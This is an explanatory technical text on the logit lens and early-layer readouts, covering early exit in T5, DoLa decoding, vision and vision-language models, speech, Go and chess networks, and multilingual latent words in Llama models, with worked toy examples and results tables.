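Early exit, which Kaya and colleagues used on image networks, can also save computation in language models. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied it to a version of Google's T5 that has eight layers in its decoder, the part that writes the output. For each new token, the system repeats three steps:

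1. Run the next layer and decode its hidden state into probabilities.
2. Compute a confidence score, such as the difference between the two highest probabilities.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, output the top token and stop. Otherwise, return to the first step.

In the original toy model, the two highest probabilities at the middle layer are 0.50 for "the" and 0.30 for "Rome", a difference of 0.20. At the last layer the difference is 0.42. With a threshold of 0.15 on this difference, the model would stop at the middle layer and output "the", while with a threshold of 0.4 it would continue to the last layer and output "Paris".

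The team trained T5 on a weighted average of the losses from all its layers, which helped those layers produce readable predictions. This method is similar to the deep supervision of image networks. T5's early readouts are therefore weak evidence about the early readouts of a model trained only on its final output.

When a model skips layers for one token, later tokens lack some of the hidden states their attention needs. Schuster and colleagues filled the gaps by copying the last computed state into the skipped layers. To test this, they stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's. On news summaries, the model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its score for overlap with reference summaries fell only from 38.32 to 38.24.

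A real system can't use this rule, since it requires the final answer in advance. The figure of 1.53 also doesn't show where the model's answer settles, because the rule stops at the first layer that matches the final answer, even if the next layer would give a different one. Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth, by contrast, counts a match only if it holds through all later layers.

The threshold comes from a statistical test. The user chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting with a strict threshold and lowering it step by step, the system measures the average difference d on n sample prompts. If d is below δ, it computes

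p = e^(−2n(δ − d)²)

The value p is an upper limit on the chance of seeing an average difference as small as d if the true average were above δ. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives p = 0.007, which is below the 0.05 cut-off, so the threshold passes. An average difference of 0.08 gives p = 0.45, so the threshold fails. The system stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. In practice, the team used a tighter version of this formula.

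The procedure guarantees, with 95% probability, that the average difference from the full model's output stays within the tolerance on new prompts of the same kind as the samples. It doesn't limit the difference on any single prompt or ensure that the answers are correct. A second version instead limits how much worse the output may be than the full model's when judged against reference answers.

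The table gives results for the first version, using the difference between the two highest probabilities as the confidence score.

| Task | Layers used, δ = 0.1 | Speed-up | Layers used, δ = 0.25 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 | 1.41× | 2.62 | 2.57× |
| English–French translation | 3.35 | 2.01× | 1.76 | 2.83× |
| Question answering | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.03 | 1.88× |

The second version reached a 3.53× speed-up on summaries with a tolerance of 0.05. But scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer takes a lot of computation. At δ = 0.1, the decoder used more than twice as many arithmetic operations for summarising as the full model. Summarising was still faster because the hardware can start on the next layer while it scores the current one. These speed-ups come from a small, specially trained model and may not carry over to the much deeper models now in use.

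Later systems measure confidence or set the threshold differently. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) compares three confidence measures and finds that entropy best separates correct early predictions from incorrect ones. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) describes a system that updates its threshold as it generates text, based on how often its early predictions match the full model's.

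### Subtracting an early layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used early readouts in the opposite way. They ran all the layers and then favoured tokens whose probability had risen since an earlier one. They expected this to reduce factual errors, on the view that later layers contribute more factual knowledge. For each token t,

score of t = log p_final(t) − log p_early(t)

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. Tokens whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's are excluded. In the toy model, with the middle layer as the early one, the method gives the following result.

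| Token | Early probability | Final probability | Final ÷ early | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.18 | 0.66 | 3.61 | 0.79 |
| Rome | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| blue | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.30 | excluded |

Without the exclusion rule, "blue" would rank above "the", because its tiny probability fell by a smaller factor.

The method can also change the top answer. In the paper's illustration, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers. If Seattle stayed at 0.5 and Olympia rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the ratios of later to earlier probability would be 1 and 6, and Olympia would become the top answer.

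For each token, the system chooses the early layer from a set of candidates by picking the one whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure built from KL divergence. In an example from LLaMA 7B, the readouts for words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, and those for names and dates kept changing until the last few.

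Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models from 2023. The table shows changes in per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
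| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 12 to 17 points is in the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. For the 33B model, truthfulness alone fell by 6 points, but the combined score rose because the model declined to answer 8.2% of the time instead of 38.1%. On multiple-choice questions, the share for which the model ranked the right option first rose from 25.6% to 32.2% for the 7B model but changed by no more than 1.2 points for the three larger models.

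DoLa changes the output scores without altering any hidden state, so its gains don't show that later layers add facts. Early readouts often favour common tokens, and subtracting those readouts penalises common tokens regardless of what the later layers contribute.

DoLa's subtraction also boosts whatever late layers add, including errors. In Halawi and colleagues' prompts with rotated labels, late attention heads made the wrong label more likely. DoLa would probably amplify that mistake, while stopping at an earlier layer would reduce it.

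## Image, speech and game-playing networks, 2023 to 2026

A network's final step can score any hidden state of the right length, whatever kind of input the network takes. Since 2023, researchers have applied this step to hidden states from the inner layers of networks that process photographs, speech and board games. Some of these networks score words, while others score image categories or moves.

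### Image patches and class vectors

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which takes the place of a token. Most designs add an extra position, called the class position, which starts from the same vector for every photograph. After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the class position by a matrix with one row per class and does not use the final states of the patches. Training therefore does not directly push the patch states to align with the rows of that matrix.

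Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the matrix to the patches anyway, at every layer. They measured how highly each patch ranked the photograph's correct class:

identifiability = 1 − (number of classes scoring above the correct one) / (number of classes)

With 1,000 classes, a correct class in 11th place still gets 0.99, so a high average doesn't mean the right class ranked first. For the last layer, the team therefore counted only patches with a score of exactly 1. These made up 60.7% of patches in ViT-B/32, a 12-layer network with large patches, and 72.6% in a 24-layer network with smaller patches. The lowest share among the seven networks was 52.1%, in one that averages its patch states before classifying, and an average can favour the right class even when many of the patches don't.

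The mean score rose with depth in all seven networks. Patches that showed the object reached high scores at earlier layers than background patches did, but the background also scored highly in the deeper layers. A patch of grass can therefore read out as "zebra" even if it contains no part of the zebra.

Vilas and colleagues tested where the class information in ViT-B/32 came from. Blocking attention between patches cut the share of patches that ranked the correct class first from 60.7% to 0.12%, while blocking attention from the patches to the class position changed nothing. So the patches depend on one another but not on the class position. After they removed all the patches showing the object, 38.7% of background patches still ranked the correct class first, down from 56.2%, which suggests that the class vectors also reflect typical surroundings.

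The team also used the readout to estimate which patches mattered to the network's decision. At each layer, they computed the loss from the class position's readout and measured how much it would fall if that position's attention to a given patch increased. Ranking patches this way let them remove up to 60% without lowering accuracy. Linear probes often decoded the class more accurately from the inner layers, but their scores did not predict which patches the network needed. The comparison somewhat favours the reused classifier, because the team used it to rank patches by estimated influence but ranked them with probes only by how well the class could be decoded.

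### Words for parts of a picture

Given a picture and a question, a vision-language model answers in text. In LLaVA 1.5, an image encoder called CLIP turns the picture into 576 patch vectors. A small network called an adapter converts each vector to the length of a language model's hidden state. The language model then processes these vectors as if they were the first 576 tokens of its prompt, followed by the question. Each patch has a hidden state at every layer, so the logit lens can assign the patch a word.

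A word read from a patch is informative only if the patch's state still describes that part of the picture. CLIP mixes information between patches and produces "register" positions, which are background patches with unusually long vectors that seem to hold information about the whole image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested where LLaVA stores information about an object by replacing some of the 576 patch vectors with an average vector. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

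| Vectors replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object's patches and their neighbours | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Patches with the highest gradient-based scores | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Random patches | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Registers | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The object's own region matters far more than a random set of similar size, and its immediate surroundings hold part of the information. The result for registers is weaker evidence because each image had only about three, and replacing five patches with high gradient-based scores had little more effect. The team also kept only images in which LLaVA failed to identify the object once noise covered it, which excluded objects the model could guess from the rest of the scene.

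Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 images with larger objects. In the best layer for each image, on average layer 25.7 of 33, the object's name was the top token at 23.7% of the object's patches. A second model, Qwen2-VL-2B, reached only 6.5%. These figures are raised by choosing the best layer for each image and lowered by requiring the exact name. On a patterned sweater, for example, the patches decoded to "swe", "cross" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond".

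It is surprising that the method works here at all, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. Some readouts also have no apparent role in the answer. In a picture of apples, background patches decoded to numbers that might be counts, but replacing those patches did not change the model's description.

To test whether the model uses the object's positions directly, the team blocked attention from the object's patches and their neighbours to the last position of the prompt. Blocking it in the middle-to-late layers reduced performance to 82% of its original level, and blocking it in every layer reduced it to 67%. Much of the information can therefore reach the answer by other routes.

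The top token at a patch may also be a likely next word instead of a description of the patch. *LatentLens* compares patch states with the hidden states of words in context, rather than with class vectors. At one patch where this comparison gave "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because "potato" often follows "couch". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found patches that decoded to commas and articles in the late layers. Removing a bias towards text from the hidden states changed the readouts to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

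### Detecting and removing invented objects

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to detect such objects in captions from LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. For each object a caption named, they computed

internal confidence = highest probability of the object's name at any patch and any layer

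Real objects tended to have higher internal confidence than invented ones. Internal confidence separated the two groups better than the probability the model gave the word when writing the caption, improving average precision by 22% for LLaVA and 47% for InstructBLIP. But the score is a maximum over more than 18,000 combinations of patch and layer in LLaVA, so one stray readout can make an invented object look real. It is also less reliable for names that span several tokens, because the team used the most probable token, which may also occur in other words.

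The team then removed objects by editing the patch states. They took the language model's hidden state t for the object's name and subtracted a multiple of it from each patch state h that had a positive dot product with t:

new h = h − α · (h · t) / (length of t)² · t

If a toy patch state is (1.5, 0.5) and t is (1, 1), then α = 1 gives (0.5, −0.5), which has no component along t. The team used larger values, 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA. With α = 3.5, the toy state becomes (−2, −3), so the edit reverses the component along t.

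Edits that each targeted one object removed 83.3% of the invented objects from InstructBLIP's captions and 86.0% from LLaVA's, but only 16.2% and 6.9% of the real objects. Wrongly flagging a real object therefore does less harm, because the object will usually stay in the caption.

Jiang and colleagues automated the editing by removing every object whose internal confidence fell below a threshold. On 500 images, with beam search generating the text both with and without editing, the number of invented objects fell from 564 to 419 (25.7%) for InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 (23.8%) for LLaVA. OPERA, an existing method for reducing invented objects, left 472 and 462 respectively, so editing was only slightly better than OPERA for LLaVA.

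The team used the same probabilities to outline objects. They had LLaVA name the main object in a picture, then marked the patches where that name was probable. This correctly classified 76.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 75.6% for a method that uses only the image encoder.

### Training patches to decode to the right words

The maps are often poor in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) attribute this to the language model's attention layers, which mix information from the patches and the text. Ordinary training computes the loss only at the answer's token positions, so it doesn't directly encourage a patch state to keep representing its own part of the image.

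They therefore fine-tuned models with a second loss, based on boxes that human annotators had drawn around objects. For an object with the name v,

lens loss = average of −log p(v) over patches inside the box + average of −log(1 − p(v)) over patches outside it

total loss = next-token loss + 0.5 · lens loss

Suppose a patch has the toy state (0.5, 1.0), which gives Paris a probability of 0.18. If "Paris" names something inside the box and the patch is also inside it, the loss is 1.7 and training moves the state towards the class vector for Paris. If the patch is outside the box, the loss is 0.2 and training lowers the probability of Paris.

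Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply the loss only at the last layer. No later layer uses a patch's last-layer state, so that state can't affect the answer. Any benefit to the answers must come from how the loss changes the weights and the earlier layers. They report sharper maps for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, fewer invented objects, and no loss of accuracy on general questions about images.

As with GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers, a clear readout from a model trained this way isn't evidence about the original model. The loss also directly rewards sharper maps, so the improvements on other tasks are better evidence that the patches have become more useful to the model.

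### Errors despite encoded evidence

A model that calls a red traffic light green may have failed to encode the colour, or may have encoded it but not used it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 6,000 images and questions about an object's colour, material or shape.

The VELens method applies the logit lens to the patches inside a box around the object and compares the correct word with its alternatives. If the correct answer is "yellow" and the word outranks three of four other colours at a patch, the patch scores 0.75, wherever "yellow" ranks in the whole vocabulary. The method combines the patch scores into one number per layer. A small classifier trained on annotated images then uses these numbers to decide whether evidence for the word is present, and a similar classifier checks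 for evidence of the object itself. Together the two checks had AUROCs of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

VELens found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The classifiers can be wrong, so the team also derived a lower limit by making the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object:

lower limit = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after blurring)

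If the method found no evidence in 16% of errors, and in 69% after blurring, the limit would be 1 − 0.16/0.69, or 77%. The reported limits are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the method finds no evidence at least as often in images that truly lack it as in blurred ones.

In both models the patches come before the question, so the patch states can't contain information from the question. This rules out one way for the answer to leak into the readout. However, VELens receives the object's location from the annotations, while the model has to find the object itself. Evidence that a classifier can extract may also be in a form that later layers can't use.

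Veikherman and colleagues tested the second possibility in part by increasing the models' attention to the object's region. This corrected errors twice as often when VELens had found evidence as when it had not. The difference supports their distinction between the two kinds of error but doesn't confirm the exact percentages.

### Listening and speaking

Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time. At each short time step, the model takes in the user's audio tokens and produces its own text and audio tokens, which mostly represent silence while the user is talking. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to one such model, PersonaPlex.

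While the user spoke, the middle layers decoded to words the user was likely to say next. In a question about the "pros and cons" of renewable energy, the readouts after "their" included "own" and "pro", and those after "and" included "con" and "cons". When the model spoke, the readouts followed its own speech instead.

Audio tokens have no readable names, so the team measured probabilities instead of inspecting top tokens. The user score was the probability of the user's next audio token, and the model score was the average probability of the model's own current text and audio tokens. Across 100 conversations, the user score was high while the user spoke. When the user finished, it dropped and the model score rose. In the final layers, the user score stayed low and the model score stayed high throughout, because those layers have to produce the model's output even when it is silence. Reading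 only the final layers would therefore have missed the prediction of the user's speech.

When a user interrupted the model, the first score took seven or eight time steps, about 0.6 seconds, to recover. The team suspected that the model was missing the beginning of the interruption. They tested this with questions whose first word is essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" Adding a steering vector, based on the difference between hidden states while listening and while speaking, raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 45% and the share of replies that mentioned the first word or a synonym from 40% to 72%. This is causal evidence that the slow change in the hidden state contributes to the problem.

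### Moves in Go

A game-playing network can be a classifier over moves. The policy head of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, scores the 361 points of the board and the option to pass. Leela Zero is a convolutional network rather than a transformer, but each of its 40 residual blocks outputs a 19 × 19 grid with 256 channels, so the policy head can take the output of any block as input. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) reports the results of applying the policy head to each block in turn.

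On two example boards, the moves with the highest final scores already stood out after block 10, but the full distribution remained noisy and did not come close to the final one until after block 30. The average KL divergence over 50 boards from real games showed the general trend. Unlike a transformer, Leela Zero sets negative values to zero after each addition, so its hidden state is not a simple running sum. The readouts suggest that information still stays in much the same channels and board positions throughout the network.

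*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* also examined ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The chase usually succeeds unless the defender has a stone in its path. Leela Zero gave the chasing move a typical probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked.

The researchers copied one channel of the first five blocks from boards with a blocked path into boards with a clear one. This moved the log-probability of the chasing move 79.9% of the way to its value on the blocked boards. But the first ten blocks had almost no direct effect on the policy head. The network therefore records very early whether the ladder works, and later blocks convert this record into a preference for a move, which is mainly what a policy readout reflects.

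Convolution also limits how much of the board can affect an early readout. Information can travel at most two points in each direction per block, so a stone on the far side of the board can't influence the first readouts. In a transformer, attention can connect distant positions in a single layer.

### Moves in chess

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a sequence position. The network computes a move's logit from the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

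The network normalises its residual stream after every addition, as BERT does, which causes problems for the ordinary logit lens. To read a layer, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek therefore set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward parts to zero but kept the later normalisations (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). In a transformer that does not normalise its stream, this gives the ordinary logit lens. They then had the readouts of different layers play against each other and calculated their Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength.

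| Readout after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2,268 |

The last three of the 15 layers account for 60% of the total gain. Until the final layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking, while the entropy stayed about the same. The network therefore changes which moves it ranks highest from layer to layer, instead of gradually concentrating probability on one move. In one puzzle, the readouts ranked queen moves highest at the input, then captures, then checks by layer 9, then a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the winning knight sacrifice only at the output.

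In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". After filtering for hard positions, they had 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate.

Because there is a readout after the input and after every layer, some will succeed early by luck, as with the internal classifiers on image networks. The team reduced this problem by keeping only puzzles where the full network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played. They also repeated the experiments from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. As in solved puzzles, changing the hidden states of squares involved in future winning moves changed the probability of the correct first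 move, though by somewhat less.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention part, so the final feed-forward part must have displaced it. The correct moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

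The team concluded that the late layers favour safe play. When they changed the hidden states to counter that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is stronger evidence of an override than an early readout alone. But since 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, a push towards aggressive play would favour many of them even if the network had not calculated the winning line. The claim that it did calculate the line therefore needs the look-ahead experiments as support.

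### What the method needs

A layer's scores are readable only if the network chooses from a list of classes that mean something to the reader. A vision transformer can assign a patch of grass only to the categories it was trained on, which may not include grass. A language model's vocabulary covers far more, but it also contains word fragments and punctuation. Where the classes have no readable names, as with audio tokens, researchers can still track the probability of a class they already know to be correct. Leela Chess Zero has an output that estimates the chance of winning rather than choosing among moves. Applying that output to earlier layers could show how the estimate changes, but not which moves the network is evaluating.

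The layers' hidden states must also have the same dimensions and use roughly the same coordinates. Leela Zero's hidden states all have the same dimensions because its grid size and number of channels stay constant. Most convolutional image networks shrink the grid and add channels with depth, so the final classifier doesn't fit their earlier layers, and researchers have to train probes for those instead.

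## Words in the middle layers that the model never outputs, 2024 to 2026

The top-ranked word in a middle layer's readout sometimes appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Llama 2 translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, several of its middle layers decode to "flower". Such a word could be a step in the computation, or it could be the token whose class vector happens to lie closest to a hidden state that represents something else. Researchers have studied this question mainly through translation and through multi-step problems with known intermediate results.

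### English words on non-English prompts

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested the three Llama 2 models, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese only 0.13%. Since the whole came to two trillion tokens, the Chinese share was still 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the models to handle simple words. The team used three tasks:

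- Translation: the prompt gives four words with their translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate.
- Repetition: the format is the same, but both words in each pair are identical, so the model only has to copy.
- Cloze: the model fills in the missing word in a short description, such as one of a ball as something used in soccer and basketball.

The team needed answers that belonged clearly to one language, which many tokens don't. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. They found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. For German, French and Russian, they dropped any word that began with the same token as its English equivalent. Because many of the remaining words take several tokens, they added up the probabilities of all possible beginnings:

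P(language) = sum of p_t over all tokens t that could begin the right word in that language

For "flower", the sum includes "flower", "flow", "fl" and "f", each with and without a leading space. Many other words also start with short prefixes like "f", so the sum can overstate the support for "flower".

All three models showed the same pattern on the translation and cloze tasks. The table gives the three phases for the largest model when it translated into Chinese.

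| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

In the first half of the network, the readout showed almost no preference among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, with an entropy close to the 15 or so bits of an even distribution. Over the next 30 layers, it concentrated on a few tokens, and the English version of the right answer was more probable than the Chinese one. The same pattern appeared in translations into the other languages and in a test on Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer.

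Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its translators, trained on the final output, would have learned to turn a state close to "flower" into the Chinese word for it.

The English phase was weaker on the repetition task, and Chinese words rose at the same time as English ones or faster. The team suggests that the detour through English shrinks when a language's words have their own tokens. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. The Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet they overtook their English equivalents in the middle layers when the 7B model copied them.

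### A pivot language or a shared concept

The English words have two main explanations. The model might convert its input into English, work with the English word, and translate the result at the end. Or the middle layers might represent a concept that belongs to no language, and the nearest class vectors might be English because most of the training text was. Wendler and colleagues favour the second.

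They support it with a measure they call token energy, which compares a hidden state h with all the class vectors:

energy² = (average squared cosine between h and the class vectors) / (average squared cosine between pairs of class vectors)

In the largest model, the energy stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as Chinese overtook English. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the token scores. Those directions could hold the context, the target language, or a concept that no single word expresses. But low energy only shows that there is room for such information, because a state that contained the English word along with many other things would also have low energy.

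The toy model can show how an English word could score highest in a middle layer without any translation into English. Suppose its hidden states have a third coordinate and its vocabulary includes the French token "bleu". The class vectors are (−1, −1, 0) for "blue" and (−0.8, −0.8, 1) for "bleu", and the other tokens' vectors have a third coordinate of zero. When the prompt is a request for the French word for the Spanish "azul", the hidden state at a middle layer is (−1.5, −1.5, 0), and a later layer adds (0, 0, 2) because the answer should be in French.

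| Token | Logit, middle layer | Probability, middle layer | Logit, last layer | Probability, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 3 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.20 |
| bleu | 2.4 | 0.35 | 4.4 | 0.80 |
| Paris, Rome, the | −3 each | 0.002 each | −3 each | below 0.001 each |

The first two coordinates represent the colour and the third represents the language. At the middle layer the third coordinate is zero, so nothing in the state marks the answer as English. "Blue" ranks first only because its class vector lines up slightly better with the colour. A model that translated "azul" into English first could produce the same readout, so the readout can't distinguish between the two explanations.

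### Swapping the concept and the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model handles the concept and the language separately. In one example, Llama 2 7B translates "book" from German to Italian in the first run and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the second. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the same layer of the second run and let the remaining layers run, and the result depended on which layer they patched.

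| Layer of the copied state | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the state before layer 12 makes little difference, because later attention layers can still bring in both the word and the target language from the second prompt. Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state determines the output language, while the word still comes from the second prompt. After layer 16, it determines both the language and the word. These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts.

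This order helps to interpret the English phase. In the 7B model, English words become prominent in the readout around the middle of its 32 layers, where the hidden state already carries the instruction to answer in Italian or Chinese. English words still score highly there, presumably because the model stores the instruction in directions that don't yet affect the class scores much. The order may not hold for other tasks. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts in several languages.

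The swap results have two possible explanations. The model could represent the concept independently of any language, or it could hold a German or French version of the word and apply a translation rule for that pair of languages. To test which was right, Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states for the same concept from prompts in several input languages. They inserted the average at the last token of the word to be translated, in a chosen layer and all later ones. If the states were tied to particular languages, the average should be unusable, but the model translated better with it than with states from a single language. The team reports similar results for six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and a model could also define the averaged concept.

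These experiments are good evidence that hidden states from different languages share a component that the model can use, which counts against separate translation rules for each pair of languages. They are weaker evidence that this component is neutral between languages, because it could be English-like. If the model had converted "Buch", "livre" and "libro" into the same English representation, averaging would leave that representation unchanged, and translation would still work. Averaging can also improve performance by cancelling features of individual prompts.

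### Models with a different mix of training languages

If English leads because it dominates the training text, a different training mix should change the readouts. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Aya-23 was trained on balanced data from 23 languages, Llama 3.1 was trained mainly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2 is Llama 2 with about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on Chinese text. The team gave the models 54 translation tasks and added up the probabilities of all listed synonyms in each of 13 languages.

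When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, its readouts in layers 20 to 27 contained words from several languages, including Japanese, though English was still the strongest. In Llama 3.1, English was the strongest until the last layers, and few other languages appeared. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese was the strongest through most of the network.

Across all the tasks, Aya-23's language probabilities differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for at least seven languages, including Chinese, Japanese, German and Spanish. The output language also mattered more than the input language. Its presence in a task changed the readout for 12 of the 13 languages, compared with seven for the input language.

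The shift towards Chinese in Chinese-LLaMA-2 fits the idea that readouts favour the language with the best-developed tokens. The example can't prove this, because the answer was also in Chinese, and an early Chinese word may just be the answer appearing early. The Aya-23 example has a similar problem, because English was its source language. The formula in Trinley and colleagues' paper omits the final normalisation, which makes the probabilities depend on the length of the hidden state as well as its direction. Differences between models in how that length grows with depth could therefore affect the comparison.

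Balanced training did not remove the preference for English, and the leading language can vary within one model. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which Japanese models alternated between English and Japanese, depending on the target language.

### Foreign words in Latin letters

Some middle-layer tokens are pieces of the output word in a different script, rather than English words. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) call this latent romanisation in *RomanLens*. They asked Llama 2 7B to translate the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi. The model's answer, "darwaza" in Latin letters, was in the Devanagari script, but in layers 20 to 29 the logit lens sometimes returned Latin-letter pieces such as "aza" and "j".

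To measure it, they had the model generate words in seven languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Tamil, Georgian and Chinese. They counted how often a piece of the romanised answer had a probability above 0.1 in each of the last ten layers. They chose this threshold because it gave fewer errors than 0.05 or 0.01. They accepted only the whole romanised word or its beginning at the first step of a word, any part of it at middle steps, and the whole word or its ending at the last step.

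Short word pieces are a weakness of the method because a single letter can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the word. Longer pieces can also be ambiguous. When Llama 2 13B translated "flower" into Malayalam, an intermediate readout was "push". Saji and colleagues interpret it as the beginning of "pushpam", a Malayalam word for flower, but "push" is also an English verb. Their interpretation is plausible only because of the context.

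They also found that the answer became readable one or two layers earlier when the model had to write the target language in Latin letters. In a separate patching experiment, hidden states from romanised and native-script inputs conveyed concepts similarly well, which suggests that the two scripts share representations at the input. This experiment doesn't test whether the model needs a romanised piece in a late layer to produce its output.

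Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the same effect in transliteration, where a model changes the script but keeps the word. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote 130 Malayalam words in five other scripts, including Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic. Romanised pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, more often than in the translation, repetition and cloze tasks of *RomanLens*. When Llama 2 13B rewrote "kaduva", the Malayalam word for "tiger", in Devanagari, the readouts included "ka", "adu" and "va".

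The vocabulary may account for some of this. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into byte-level pieces that are unreadable on their own. When a hidden state represents the sound of a word, the only readable token with a class vector nearby may therefore be in Latin letters. A different tokenizer might change the readout even if the model represented sounds the same way.

Gurgurov and colleagues then computed the average difference between hidden states for native and romanised versions of the same Hindi or Arabic sentences. Adding a multiple of this difference at every layer switched the output from one script to the other while largely preserving its meaning. A direction averaged over Hindi and Arabic also turned most outputs in scripts not used to compute it, including Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. The opposite direction led to different scripts, sometimes moving Polish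 towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script.

They then searched for the attention heads responsible, measuring how much each one changed the margin between scripts:

margin = log(sum of e^(z_t) over native-script tokens) − log(sum of e^(z_t) over Latin-script tokens)

Five heads, all between layers 20 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, had the strongest effects. The team copied these heads' outputs from a run on a Devanagari prompt into a run on a romanised one. Copying them only for the first generated token switched 36% of the replies to Devanagari, and copying them for every token switched all of the replies. Random heads had no such effect. The team found no small group of heads that produced Latin script in the opposite direction.

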